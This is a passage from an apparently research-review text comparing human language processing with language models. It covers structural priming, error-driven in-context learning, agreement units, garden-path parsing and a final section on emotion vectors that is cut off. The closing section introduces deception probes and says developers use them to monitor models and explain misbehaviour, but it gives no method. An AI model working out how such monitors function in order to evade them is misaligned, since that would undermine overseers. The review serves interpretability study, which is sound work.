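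The results of Chattaraj and Raj don't fit well with *Unable to Forget*. Even with only three values per category, when the models were asked for the latest value, most of their wrong answers came from near the start. The models were right about 94% of the time at that level, so a few weak models may have produced most of these errors. The paper does not break the errors down by model, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

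## Structural priming and in-context learning

People tend to reuse the grammar of a sentence they have just heard, even when the new sentence shares none of its words. Psychologists call this structural priming, and language models do something similar. One theory explains priming in people as learning by correcting errors, and some researchers have used the resemblance to argue that in-context learning works the same way.

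### Verb bias and surprising primes

English speakers can describe the same event with "She gave the child the ball" (the double-object form) or "She gave the ball to the child" (the prepositional form). In a typical priming experiment, a person hears a sentence in one form, called the prime, and then describes an unrelated picture. *The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming* reports that in Kathryn Bock's classic 1986 study, adults produced 23% more prepositional than double-object descriptions after a prepositional prime, and 22% more double-object ones after a double-object prime.

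Priming occurs even when the prime and the description have different verbs, nouns and prepositions. Psychologists therefore take it as evidence that people represent the structure of a sentence separately from its words.

The size of the effect depends partly on verb bias, a verb's tendency to occur in one form more than the other. According to *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?*, "give" is more common in the double-object form and "bring" in the prepositional form, so "gave the ball to the child" is slightly more surprising than "brought the ball to the child". Surprising primes tend to have larger effects, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. *Aligning Developmental and Processing Accounts of Implicit and Statistical Learning* describes evidence from recorded speech that prepositional primes had more influence if their verb usually took the double-object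 form. In an experiment with children aged three to six, priming was also stronger when the prime's verb appeared in its less common form.

### Leftover activation or learning from error

Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan proposed in 1998 that hearing a sentence activates a mental representation of its structure, and that some activation remains briefly, making the structure easier to use again. In 2006 Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock proposed instead that priming is a by-product of language learning. In their account, listeners constantly predict what comes next, and when a prediction is wrong they adjust their expectations in proportion to the error. This is called implicit learning because people don't notice it.

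A simple formula shows how the predictions differ. Let b be the share of the time that the prime's verb takes the prepositional form. Let s be 1 if the prime is prepositional and 0 if it is double-object. An error-driven learner then changes its preference for the prepositional form by

η(s − b),

where η is the learning rate. The table uses made-up values of 0.3 for "give", 0.8 for "bring" and 0.1 for η. It assumes that what someone learns from one verb carries over to others, and that leftover activation has a fixed effect of five percentage points.

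| Prime | Change under error-driven learning | Change under leftover activation |
|---|---|---|
| gave the ball to the child | +7 points | +5 points |
| gave the child the ball | −3 points | −5 points |
| brought the ball to the child | +2 points | +5 points |
| brought the child the ball | −8 points | −5 points |

Only error-driven learning predicts the inverse frequency effect. On this account, the more a prime verb is biased towards the prepositional form, the weaker the later preference for that form, whichever form the prime takes. On the leftover activation account, the verb's bias has no effect on the later preference. Researchers have since looked for these patterns in language models.

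Other evidence favours learning. Priming can survive ten unrelated sentences, which is a long time for leftover activation to last. It also occurs in people with amnesia who remember the prime sentences poorly. However, the extra priming from repeating the verb fades quickly, so many psychologists think learning and leftover activation both contribute.

The inverse frequency effect is weaker evidence for learning than it may seem. Researchers have found it under a variety of conditions, and in some of them learning may not be needed to explain it. For example, people might pay more attention to an unexpected sentence and so activate its structure more strongly.

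### Evidence of abstract structure in models

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured priming by putting a prime in front of a target sentence and calculating

log P(target | prime in the same form) − log P(target | prime in the other form).

One target was "The professor sent the tea to the band". The matching prime was "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the other prime was "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The two primes have almost the same words, so a positive score suggests that the form caused the effect. In the main set of sentences, the prime and target shared no words, not even "a" or "to", and the researchers excluded pairs with closely associated meanings.

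Two of the larger GPT-2 models showed priming for both double-object and prepositional sentences. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime 72.1% of the time for the double-object form and 65.4% for the prepositional form, where chance is 50%. The smaller GPT-2 models showed priming only for the double-object form.

Repeated words can't explain these results, but the models might have repeated a sequence of parts of speech (determiner, noun, verb and so on) without representing how they group into phrases. Sinclair and colleagues also varied sentence complexity, and concluded that the models may represent some of this grouping. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) found priming across languages, which is further evidence of abstract structure.

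GPT-2 Large also differed from people. People show similar priming after sensible sentences and after grammatical nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". In the model, priming after nonsense was weaker for double-object targets and absent for prepositional ones. Priming for both forms also dropped sharply when at most three short sentences separated the prime from the target.

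Adding more matching primes, up to five, steadily increased the effect. Sinclair and colleagues compare this with few-shot prompting, in which a model does better after seeing several examples. But their baseline was always a single prime of the other form, so some of the increase may come from having more sentences of the same general kind in the prompt, whatever their form.

### The influence of particular words

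In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) looked for the words in the target sentence where priming occurs. They tested GPT-2 Large and several versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with about seven billion parameters. When prime and target shared no words, only 26–38% of sentences showed priming in both directions. When a prime made one form more likely, it often made the other less likely than it should have been.

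Part of this trade-off comes from how priming is measured. The two targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the". If a prepositional prime makes those words more likely than a double-object prime does, it raises the priming score for the prepositional target and lowers the score for the double-object target by the same amount. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after them, the correlation between the two scores in Llama 2 Chat weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

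The most consistent priming came at the word after the first object ("to" in one target and "the" in the other). People show priming earlier, at the first object, where "ball" or "boy" already indicates the structure.

Repeating a preposition from the prime was one of the strongest predictors of priming in the models, whereas human experiments have found that repeated prepositions make little difference. This suggests that the models rely more on particular function words than people do. Some priming remained when no words were repeated, so the earlier result still holds.

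The models also showed an inverse frequency effect. Priming was stronger when the prime had higher surprisal and when its verb usually took the other form. Along with word overlap and similarity of meaning, these factors explained about a quarter of the variation in priming.

### Why the other form responds more

In these models, priming was stronger for the double-object form than for the prepositional form. Jumelet and colleagues report that people usually show the opposite pattern. Judging by Bock's figures of 23% and 22%, the difference in people can be small, but in the models it was large and consistent.

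The inverse frequency effect, in which more surprising primes have larger effects, may explain the mismatch. Most verbs in the models favoured the prepositional form, so double-object primes were more surprising. Some studies of American English have found that people use the double-object form about twice as often as the prepositional form, which would make prepositional primes more surprising to them. The same effect would then produce opposite results in people and models.

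Which form the models favour depends on the test sentences, however. In a study described below, GPT-3 strongly favoured the prepositional form when the recipient was a full noun ("the judge"), but favoured the double-object form when it was a pronoun ("her"). If the explanation is right, using pronouns should make the prepositional form easier to prime in models too.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure priming. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven models complete openings such as "The student sent the" after different primes. All seven produced both the prepositional and the double-object form most often after a prime in the same form. The prepositional form gained more in percentage points, but the double-object form grew by a larger proportion. A rise from 10% to 20%, for example, is larger in percentage points than a rise from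 1% to 4% but smaller in proportion.

These rates are approximate because an automatic classifier labelled the completions. When the researchers checked its labels by hand for three models, only 50–72% of the sentences labelled as prepositional were prepositional.

### The argument that in-context learning is error-driven

A prime can be treated as an example in a prompt, with "use this structure" as the task. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) used this idea in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* to test whether in-context learning works like gradient descent. During training, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights, making larger changes when the model's predictions are further from the correct answer. Some theorists had proposed that a model does something equivalent in its activations while it reads a prompt, even though its weights stay fixed.

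Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if in-context learning is error-driven, models should show the inverse frequency effect. They used 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of primes and targets, and the prime and target never shared a verb. They measured each verb's bias as the average of

P(prepositional) / [P(prepositional) + P(double-object)]

over sentences with that verb. They then calculated the same ratio for the targets after each prime, and checked whether it fell as the prime verb's bias rose.

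They first tried the method on a process known to be error-driven. They trained GPT-2 Small on a single prime sentence, then tested the updated model on the targets. Both lines sloped downward, but only one slope was reliable.

In the main test, the prime appeared in the prompt and the model's weights stayed fixed. The table gives the slopes for sentences with pronoun recipients.

| Model | Slope after prepositional primes | Slope after double-object primes |
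|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The 95% confidence intervals were below zero for both slopes in GPT-3 and Llama 2 13B, and for the slope after double-object primes in Llama 2 7B. In GPT-3, the form of the prime changed the later preference by about 18 percentage points. Going from a verb that never takes the prepositional form to one that always does would lower that preference by about eight points. The inverse frequency effect was smaller than ordinary priming but still substantial.

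The slopes in the larger models were also negative with full-noun recipients, but every confidence interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pronouns work better because they are more common as recipients in training text. They conclude that, at least in this case, in-context learning is error-driven and becomes more so in larger models. The trend with size is suggestive, but GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 also differ in training data.

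### Other ways to produce the same pattern

The argument assumes that only an error-driven process can produce the inverse frequency effect, a premise Zhou and colleagues take from research on people. The premise is less secure for a language model because, as Jumelet and colleagues point out, the effect already appears in the human-written text it learns from. A model might therefore have learned that writers tend to repeat a structure after using it with an unusual verb. It would have to detect the unusual combination to predict the repetition, but it wouldn't need to correct its expectations in the way that gradient descent does.

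A model could also produce the effect by inferring what kind of writer produced the text. For example, it might assign equal probability to two kinds of writer, one that doubles the usual odds of the prepositional form for every verb and one that halves them.

| Verb's usual share of prepositional sentences | Share for a writer who doubles the odds | Share for a writer who halves the odds | Chance of the first kind of writer after one prepositional sentence |
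|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 75% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% | 57% |

A prepositional sentence with the first verb is better evidence that the writer likes prepositional sentences, so it should have more influence on the next prediction. This is ordinary Bayesian inference, which other researchers have proposed as an account of in-context learning. The inference depends on surprise but doesn't require a separate error signal or anything like a weight update.

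### Turning primes into a steering vector

The 2025 study examined only the models' behaviour. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), the same researchers looked inside Llama models for what produced that behaviour. They report results mainly for Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers.

They gave the model several sentences with the same verb and structure, then recorded its activations at the verb of the last sentence, just before it had to choose between the two forms. They averaged these activations over ten such sequences to get one steering vector. They then added the vector at the same layer, at the verb of a target sentence with a different verb and no prime. If the vector carries the effect of the primes, the model should favour the primes' structure.

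They tested six layers. Vectors from layer 10 did not work reliably, and prepositional and double-object vectors often pushed the model in the same direction. From layer 15 onward, the vectors reproduced ordinary priming for all 22 target verbs.

The researchers next asked whether the vectors encode verb bias and whether the model uses it. They reduced each vector to 50 numbers and fitted a formula that predicted verb bias from them. To change the predicted bias, they made the smallest possible edit,

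change in the vector = (desired value − predicted value) · β / |β|²,

where β is the list of weights in the formula. For example, with two weights of 0.1 and 0.2, raising the prediction by 0.3 means changing the two numbers by 0.6 and 1.2. (Verb bias has to stay between 0 and 1, so the researchers made these edits on a transformed scale.)

With unedited vectors, primes whose verbs favoured the prepositional form pushed the model further towards that form. When the researchers replaced each verb's bias b with 1 − b, this relationship reversed. When they gave every verb the same extreme bias, it almost disappeared. These edits are good causal evidence that the vectors encode the strength of each verb's bias, and that this bias affects the model's later choices.

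But the unedited line slopes up, and with an inverse frequency effect it would slope down. The vectors therefore reproduce ordinary priming but not the inverse frequency effect, which had suggested error-driven learning.

### Looking for an error signal

The vectors might still contain an error signal that adding them to a new sentence fails to put to use. Zhou and colleagues defined the error as

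e = b − s,

the same mismatch as in the learning formula but with the opposite sign, so a positive error should push the model towards the double-object form. To test whether a probe could decode this error from the vectors, they trained it on 21 verbs and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation between predicted and actual errors peaked at 0.91 in the middle layers.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because the error is always negative after a prepositional prime and positive after a double-object one. If the calculation covers all 44 combinations of verb and form, a probe that recognised only the prime's form and ordered the verbs at random would still reach about 0.75. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information about the prime's form partly dominates this variable.

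They then edited the error in the vectors. From layer 15 onward, the edits changed the model's preferences as they had predicted. They write in their abstract that the model does not causally use the error signal in later production, but that claim applies to the unedited vectors. The edits show that the direction they found can influence the model's choices.

Whether it works as an error signal is harder to establish. Suppose that moving a vector along this direction changes the model's preference in proportion to the distance moved, with strength c. After a double-object prime, e equals b, and the three edits should have these effects:

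| Edit to the error | Change in e | Shift towards the prepositional form |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse its sign | −2b | 2cb |
| Set it to −1 | −(1 + b) | c(1 + b) |
| Set it to +1 | 1 − b | −c(1 − b) |

These shifts match the main features of the predicted pattern, including the steepest slope for reversing the sign. But the calculation assumes only that larger edits have larger effects, so the results don't show that the model computes an error and learns from it.

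### What the vectors leave out

The 2026 results weaken the case for error-driven in-context learning. They show that a fixed vector, which resembles leftover activation more than learning, is enough to produce ordinary priming. That case therefore rests on the inverse frequency effect alone, which the vectors do not reproduce.

These results don't refute the claim, because the vectors capture only part of what happens when a model reads a prime. Each vector comes from a single position, and the researchers add it to a single layer. Zhou and colleagues note that an error signal might appear later in the sentence, for example after the first object, when the structure becomes clear. They hypothesize that the error-driven part might work more like a temporary change to the model's computation than like an added vector.

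The way they made the vectors may also have hidden the effect. They recorded the activations at the same verb that appeared in the primes, so a vector from sentences with "give" contains the model's ordinary representation of "give" as well as any change the primes caused. Adding it to a sentence with "send" would bring in some of the bias of "give", which could produce an upward slope even if the primes' own contribution sloped downward. This would also explain why editing verb bias already worked at layer 5, before the vectors produced reliable priming.

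Researchers could check this by subtracting the model's activations for the same verb without primes, then adding only the difference to the target. They should also measure ordinary priming on the same sentences. The 2026 paper relies on the 2025 study for evidence that real primes produce the inverse frequency effect, and in that study the evidence for Llama 2 13B was clear only with pronoun recipients.

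### Other processes called priming

In semantic priming, a word makes words with related meanings easier to process, so people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor". This happens without any shared sentence structure. Language models show a similar effect, and Pucci and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which similarity of meaning predicted the effect better in GPT-3 than in people. Experiments on structural priming therefore have to control for related words.

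Repetition priming is the effect of seeing the same item again. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared it in people, base models (trained only to predict text) and instruct models (further trained to follow instructions). The researchers found the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier copies of a word best predicted priming, then ablated them in two pairs of models. Priming fell in the base models but changed little in the instruct models. Even repetition priming may therefore depend on different mechanisms in closely related models.

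Chen Sun and colleagues used "priming" in another sense in 2025. After they trained a model on a new fact, it sometimes used words from that fact in unrelated contexts. This training changes the model's weights, as training on a prime sentence does, but the effect concerns content rather than grammar. Although these processes share a name, evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the others.

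### What has returned to research on people

Chang, Dell and Bock based the theory of implicit learning on a neural network that learned grammar from its prediction errors and continued to learn while it processed primes. Language models raise the possibility that the inverse frequency effect can also occur in a system whose weights do not change. If so, finding the effect in people would not by itself show that a prime causes lasting learning, and the argument would depend more on the evidence from long delays and amnesia.

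Pucci and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Arabella Sinclair and colleagues that compared people and models more directly. The models predicted human priming less well when prime and target shared function words such as "the" and "to". For individual sentences, the models' effects could go in the opposite direction.

Models have a more practical use as measuring tools, which doesn't require them to share a mechanism with people. Psychologists use model surprisal to estimate how unexpected a prime is, and *Tracking priming-induced language recovery in aphasia with pre-trained language models* uses models to track progress in people recovering language after brain damage.

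Results from the models have not yet settled whether activation or learning explains priming in people, but they give a reason to test ordinary priming and the inverse frequency effect separately. An experimenter could vary both the prime verb's bias and the number of sentences between prime and target. If the inverse frequency effect comes from lasting learning, surprising primes should still produce more priming than expected ones after ten intervening sentences. If it comes from extra activation, that difference should disappear quickly, even if some ordinary priming remains.

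## A verb-agreement mechanism that was tested on people

Most of the human experiments suggested so far have not been run, but research on subject-verb agreement is an exception. Researchers found how one network tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, worked out which sentences should make it fail, and tested people on the same kinds of sentence.

### Agreement as a memory problem

In "The keys to the cabinet are red", the verb has to match "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". A reader must therefore remember that the subject is plural until the verb, or retrieve that information then. Psychologists call the intervening noun an attractor, and in 1991 Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller found that people make more agreement errors when its number differs from the subject's. Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones.

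Putting one clause inside another adds a second number to remember:

"The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red."

Here "keys" goes with the outer verb, "are", and "man" goes with the inner verb, "holds". The table shows which grammatical numbers the reader still needs after each part of the sentence.

| After reading | Needed for "holds" | Needed for "are" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys | – | plural |
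| that the man | singular | plural |
| near the cabinets | singular | plural |
| holds | – | plural |
| are | – | – |

If distance alone mattered, the outer verb would be harder, because seven words separate it from its subject and only three separate "man" from "holds".

### Two number units in a recurrent network

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads one word at a time and carries information from earlier words in a fixed-size state. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM trained to predict the next word of English Wikipedia text. They ablated its 1,300 units one at a time and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

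Two units stood out. Ablating one affected only singular subjects, and ablating the other affected only plural subjects. The table gives accuracy on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy", where guessing would score 50%.

| Subject and attractor | Intact | Singular unit ablated | Plural unit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2% | 54.2% | fell by less than 10% |
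| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0% | fell by less than 10% | 48.0% |

An LSTM unit updates its stored value c at each word according to

new c = f · old c + i · candidate,

where the forget gate f sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value to let in. Suppose −1 stands for singular and +1 for plural. At "boy", the unit can clear its old value (f = 0) and store the new one (i = 1), so c becomes −1. If f is then 1 and i is 0 throughout "near the cars", c is still −1 when the verb is due. If both gates were half open at "cars", c would become 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0, and the number would be lost. The gates of the two number units came close to the ideal pattern.

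Another unit tracked whether a phrase was still separating the subject from its verb and had strong connections to the number units. This suggests that grammatical structure helps control when the network stores and releases a number.

Other units also encoded number, but they switched to the number of each new noun. They were enough to get the verb right in "The boy greets", which explains why ablating the long-range units did not impair agreement when the subject and verb were close together.

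### From the units to a prediction

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020; published in *Cognition* in 2021), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues first checked that the result was not peculiar to one English network by examining 20 Italian LSTMs that had started from different random weights. On average, ablating two units was enough to reduce accuracy to chance when a singular attractor followed a plural subject.

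With so few long-range units, the network should have trouble storing two grammatical numbers at once. In the example above, the units store "plural" at "keys" and have to hold it until "are", so they are already occupied when "man" arrives. The short-range units can store "singular", but "cabinets" then replaces it with "plural". The network should therefore get "are" right and "holds" wrong, even though "holds" is much closer to its subject.

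This should happen only if the network needs both numbers at the same time and other words separate the inner subject from its verb. The researchers varied these two conditions independently. Here are English translations of their Italian examples, up to the last verb:

| | Inner subject next to its verb | Inner subject separated from its verb |
|---|---|---|
| One dependency after the other | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
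| One dependency inside the other | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

The LSTM made almost no errors when one dependency followed the other. In nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number, it did better than chance on the outer verb, and on the inner verb when that verb came right after its subject. When a phrase separated the inner verb from its subject, the network did worse than chance on that verb, usually choosing the form that matched the outer subject, whose number the long-range units were still storing.

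### The experiment on people

The researchers then gave the task to 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. Each student saw 540 sentences over two sessions. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had one verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers that included other kinds of error. The words appeared one at a time, at half-second intervals. The students pressed a key if they noticed a violation, judged the whole sentence at the end, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. Each session began with 40 practice trials.

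The researchers counted an agreement error when a participant failed to notice a verb with the wrong number. Each such sentence had only one wrong verb, so they knew whether the participant had missed the inner or the outer one. Their main analysis used sentences with plural attractors, which usually produce more errors.

If people also rely on a small long-range mechanism, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differ in number. These errors on the inner verb should be more common when a phrase separates it from its subject.

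| | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
| One dependency after the other | almost no errors | few errors |
| Differing subjects hurt the inner verb more than the outer | yes | yes (p = 0.008 with a separating phrase, p = 0.02 without) |
| A separating phrase makes this effect on the inner verb worse | yes | no significant difference |
| Inner verb with a separating phrase and differing subjects | worse than chance | slightly better than chance (p = 0.028) |

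The study plots the error rates in bar charts and does not list them as percentages. People made more errors in sentences with a separating phrase, but the number mismatch did not increase errors significantly more in those sentences than in the shorter ones.

The confirmed prediction, that people make more errors on the inner verb, is impressive because that verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is. But other mechanisms could produce the same result. In a theory called cue-based retrieval, a verb triggers a memory search for a matching subject, and similar nouns compete. Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge that one version of this theory would also predict more errors on the inner verb. The predicted effect of a separating phrase is more closely tied to the LSTM's split between long-range and short-range units, but the experiment did not confirm that effect.

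The comparison with chance is also less reliable for people than for the network, because a student who tended to answer "correct" when unsure would miss more than half of the violations she was unsure about. This bias matters less when comparing inner and outer verbs, because it should affect both. The tasks also differed. The LSTM had to choose a verb form in advance, while the students judged a verb they had already seen.

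Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with the network able to handle one long dependency and people two. This would be a working-memory limit on open grammatical dependencies rather than on letters or digits. Sentences with three dependencies could test this, although they are so hard that people might fail for other reasons.

### Whether transformers have the same limit

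The explanation for the LSTM's failure doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every word, so storing the grammatical number of "man" need not displace that of "keys". Yet *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) found a similar failure in four sizes of GPT-2. The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject, but in one condition their accuracy fell below chance when a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated the two.

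That condition had a singular inner subject between two plural nouns, as in the example with "keys", "man" and "cabinets". An English LSTM also failed on the reverse pattern, a plural between two singulars, but GPT-2 stayed above chance on it. A memory that can hold only one grammatical number should fail on both patterns. GPT-2's result looks more like a general bias towards plural verbs, made worse by two plural nouns.

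Later work on how models encode number may help explain the imbalance. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed features that marked plural nouns in Pythia-70m, and the model switched to singular verbs. Features marking singular nouns had weaker effects. Results were similar in two larger models. The models seem to mark plural explicitly and treat singular as the absence of that mark. If so, a plural attractor can contribute a misleading mark that a singular one mostly lacks. Some psychologists explain the human bias in much the same way.

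The GPT-2 comparison was also unfair because the people in the Italian experiment had received examples, instructions and feedback, while GPT-2 received none (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). In a 2024 study described in Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), Andrew Lampinen put example sentences in the prompts of two Chinchilla models. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter model did better on almost all the nested structures. Both improved further with eight examples. The LSTM's limit therefore doesn't apply to transformers in general.

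Understanding nested sentences is a harder test than choosing a verb form. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked six models questions about sentences with up to six levels of complexity. As complexity rose, accuracy fell and the models relied more on which events were plausible. People also find sentences with several levels of nesting nearly impossible to understand, so the decline alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

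Transformers can pass a subject's grammatical number to its verb through only a few components. Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found agreement information spread over many of GPT-2 Small's attention heads. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one head in a Gemma model that writes the subject's number along a single direction. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one head, which also carries it along one dimension. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training, at first using more neurons and two other heads, and the circuit shrank afterwards.

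A limit on how much a model can retrieve at once is different from a limit on how much it can store. The LSTM's units have to hold a number continuously from subject to verb. An attention head can leave both numbers at the positions of their nouns, retrieve "singular" from "man" when the model has to predict "holds", and retrieve "plural" from "keys" one word later. The difficulty for a transformer is choosing which noun to retrieve the number from.

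This makes it a closer match to cue-based retrieval than the LSTM is. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) describes a finding by Ryu and Lewis that agreement errors grow stronger as a model's attention to the attractor increases relative to its attention to the subject. That evidence is correlational, but researchers could test whether attention causes the errors in Pythia-1b by moving the head's attention from "cabinets" to "man" just before the inner verb and checking whether the model then gives "holds" a higher probability than "hold".

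### Garden-path sentences

Readers must also handle words that fit more than one structure. In "After the woman drank the water was all gone", most people first take "the water" to be what the woman drank. They slow down at "was", which reveals that "the water" is the subject of a new clause. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader towards the wrong structure.

In serial theories, people pursue one structure at a time, while in parallel theories they keep several open with different weights. Theories also differ on whether people who reach "was" repair the structure they have already built or reanalyse the words and build a new one.

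*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) looked for these processes in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b using sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are usually easier to interpret than individual neurons.

They cut off each sentence after the ambiguous noun, as in "After the politician signed the bill", and compared the probabilities of two continuations. A comma would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would mean that "the bill" starts a new clause. They then estimated how much each feature affected the relative probability of the two continuations and labelled the most influential features by hand.

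In Pythia's later layers, some features responded to subjects, others to objects and others to the ends of clauses. To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the clause-end features to match. This reversed Pythia's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 16,000 more sentences of two types. But many influential features detected only single words. One responded only to "the", which gives no reason to favour either reading.

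Features for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences, and a probe for grammatical structure also gave both readings substantial probability. This is good evidence that the models don't commit fully to one reading, but it doesn't show that they build two complete structures, because a model trained to predict the next word benefits from tracking cues for every likely continuation. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the models represent the two readings as mutually exclusive.

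### Whether models revise their first reading

Hanna and Mueller looked for repair or reanalysis by asking the models questions about complete sentences. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled," they asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?", to which the correct answer is no. Pythia scored at chance, so they analysed only Gemma, which answered correctly 71% of the time on one type of garden path and 83% on another.

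Gemma's answers depended on almost none of the features that had shaped its earlier predictions. The overlap was 0.2% for one type of sentence and zero for the other, and changing the earlier features made little difference to the answers. Hanna and Mueller take this as evidence against repair. They also found no sign of syntactic reanalysis, since many of the influential new features simply favoured "Yes" or "No".

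These negative findings are less secure than the intervention on Pythia, because the features cover only part of what the models do. Hanna and Mueller measured this coverage as

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no features) / (preference with the full model − preference with no features),

where 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference. For the two sentence types, Gemma's circuits scored 0.23 and 0.07, and Pythia's scored 3.48 and 0.20. A score of 3.48 probably means that the circuit left out many features pulling the other way. The questions also came after the sentence had ended, whereas the slowdown in human reading begins at the word that rules out the first reading.

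*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) reports a different result. Ding tested how a garden-path sentence affects later text in 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the models were more likely to treat "the baby" as an object in "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which "the deer" really was the object.

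Activation patching traced this effect to the vectors for "the deer". The model computes them before it reaches "ran" and, because of causal masking, cannot change them later. Replacing them removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models mentioned, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. But the vectors after "ran" encoded the corrected structure. These models therefore seem to add a new analysis while leaving the old one in place, which Hanna and Mueller's questions might not have detected.

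People also retain traces of the first reading. In a 2006 study by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, people completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence, and 29.1% of the time after a version with a comma that prevented the misreading. These traces need not have the same cause, since nothing suggests that people's memory of earlier words is fixed in this way.

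The size of the slowdown at "was" is more informative for theories of human parsing. If people keep several readings open, they might slow down simply because "was" is improbable under the reading they favour. Language models assign high surprisal to such words, but these values predict much smaller slowdowns than people show. Perhaps the models keep too many readings open.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this with models that build explicit grammatical structures, limiting how many they could consider at once. The models predicted larger slowdowns when they could consider fewer structures, but these were still orders of magnitude too small, even when the researchers removed the correct structure from consideration. So if surprisal is the only source of difficulty, committing to a single wrong reading can't explain the size of the human slowdown. People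 probably do some further processing at "was", and reanalysis is the leading candidate.

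## Emotion vectors, deception probes and the use of psychological names

Researchers often name the components they find inside a model with words from psychology. "Induction head" is a fairly modest example. Olsson and colleagues explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which someone who has seen B follow A expects B to follow A again. But they define an induction head by what it does with repeated random tokens, so anyone can check whether a head qualifies without deciding whether it reasons. "Emotion" and "deception" have no such agreed test. The accuracy of these names also matters more, because AI developers want to use them to monitor models and to explain why a model misbehaved.

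### Names that assume what they should show

The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the classic warning about psychological names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. His remedy, quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was for the researcher to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

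Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies the warning to tests as well as programs. AI researchers named one set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Names like this led to headlines that, for example, a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. Mitchell points out that the tests don't measure understanding in general.

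Psychological names are persuasive partly because people readily see minds in things that behave a little like people. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described moving triangles and circles as if they were chasing and fearing one another. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar tendency to see minds in text, comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. They warn that experts also slip into language that presupposes a mind, but add that a psychological description of an AI system isn't necessarily mistaken and that each capacity needs its own evidence.

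### Extracting 171 emotion concepts

Emotion is a useful test case because researchers at Anthropic named representations in a model and also intervened on it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words, including "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion, or about 205,000 stories in total. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

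The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should have been clear. They calculated the vector for each emotion as

vector = average activation in stories about this emotion − average activation across all the emotions.

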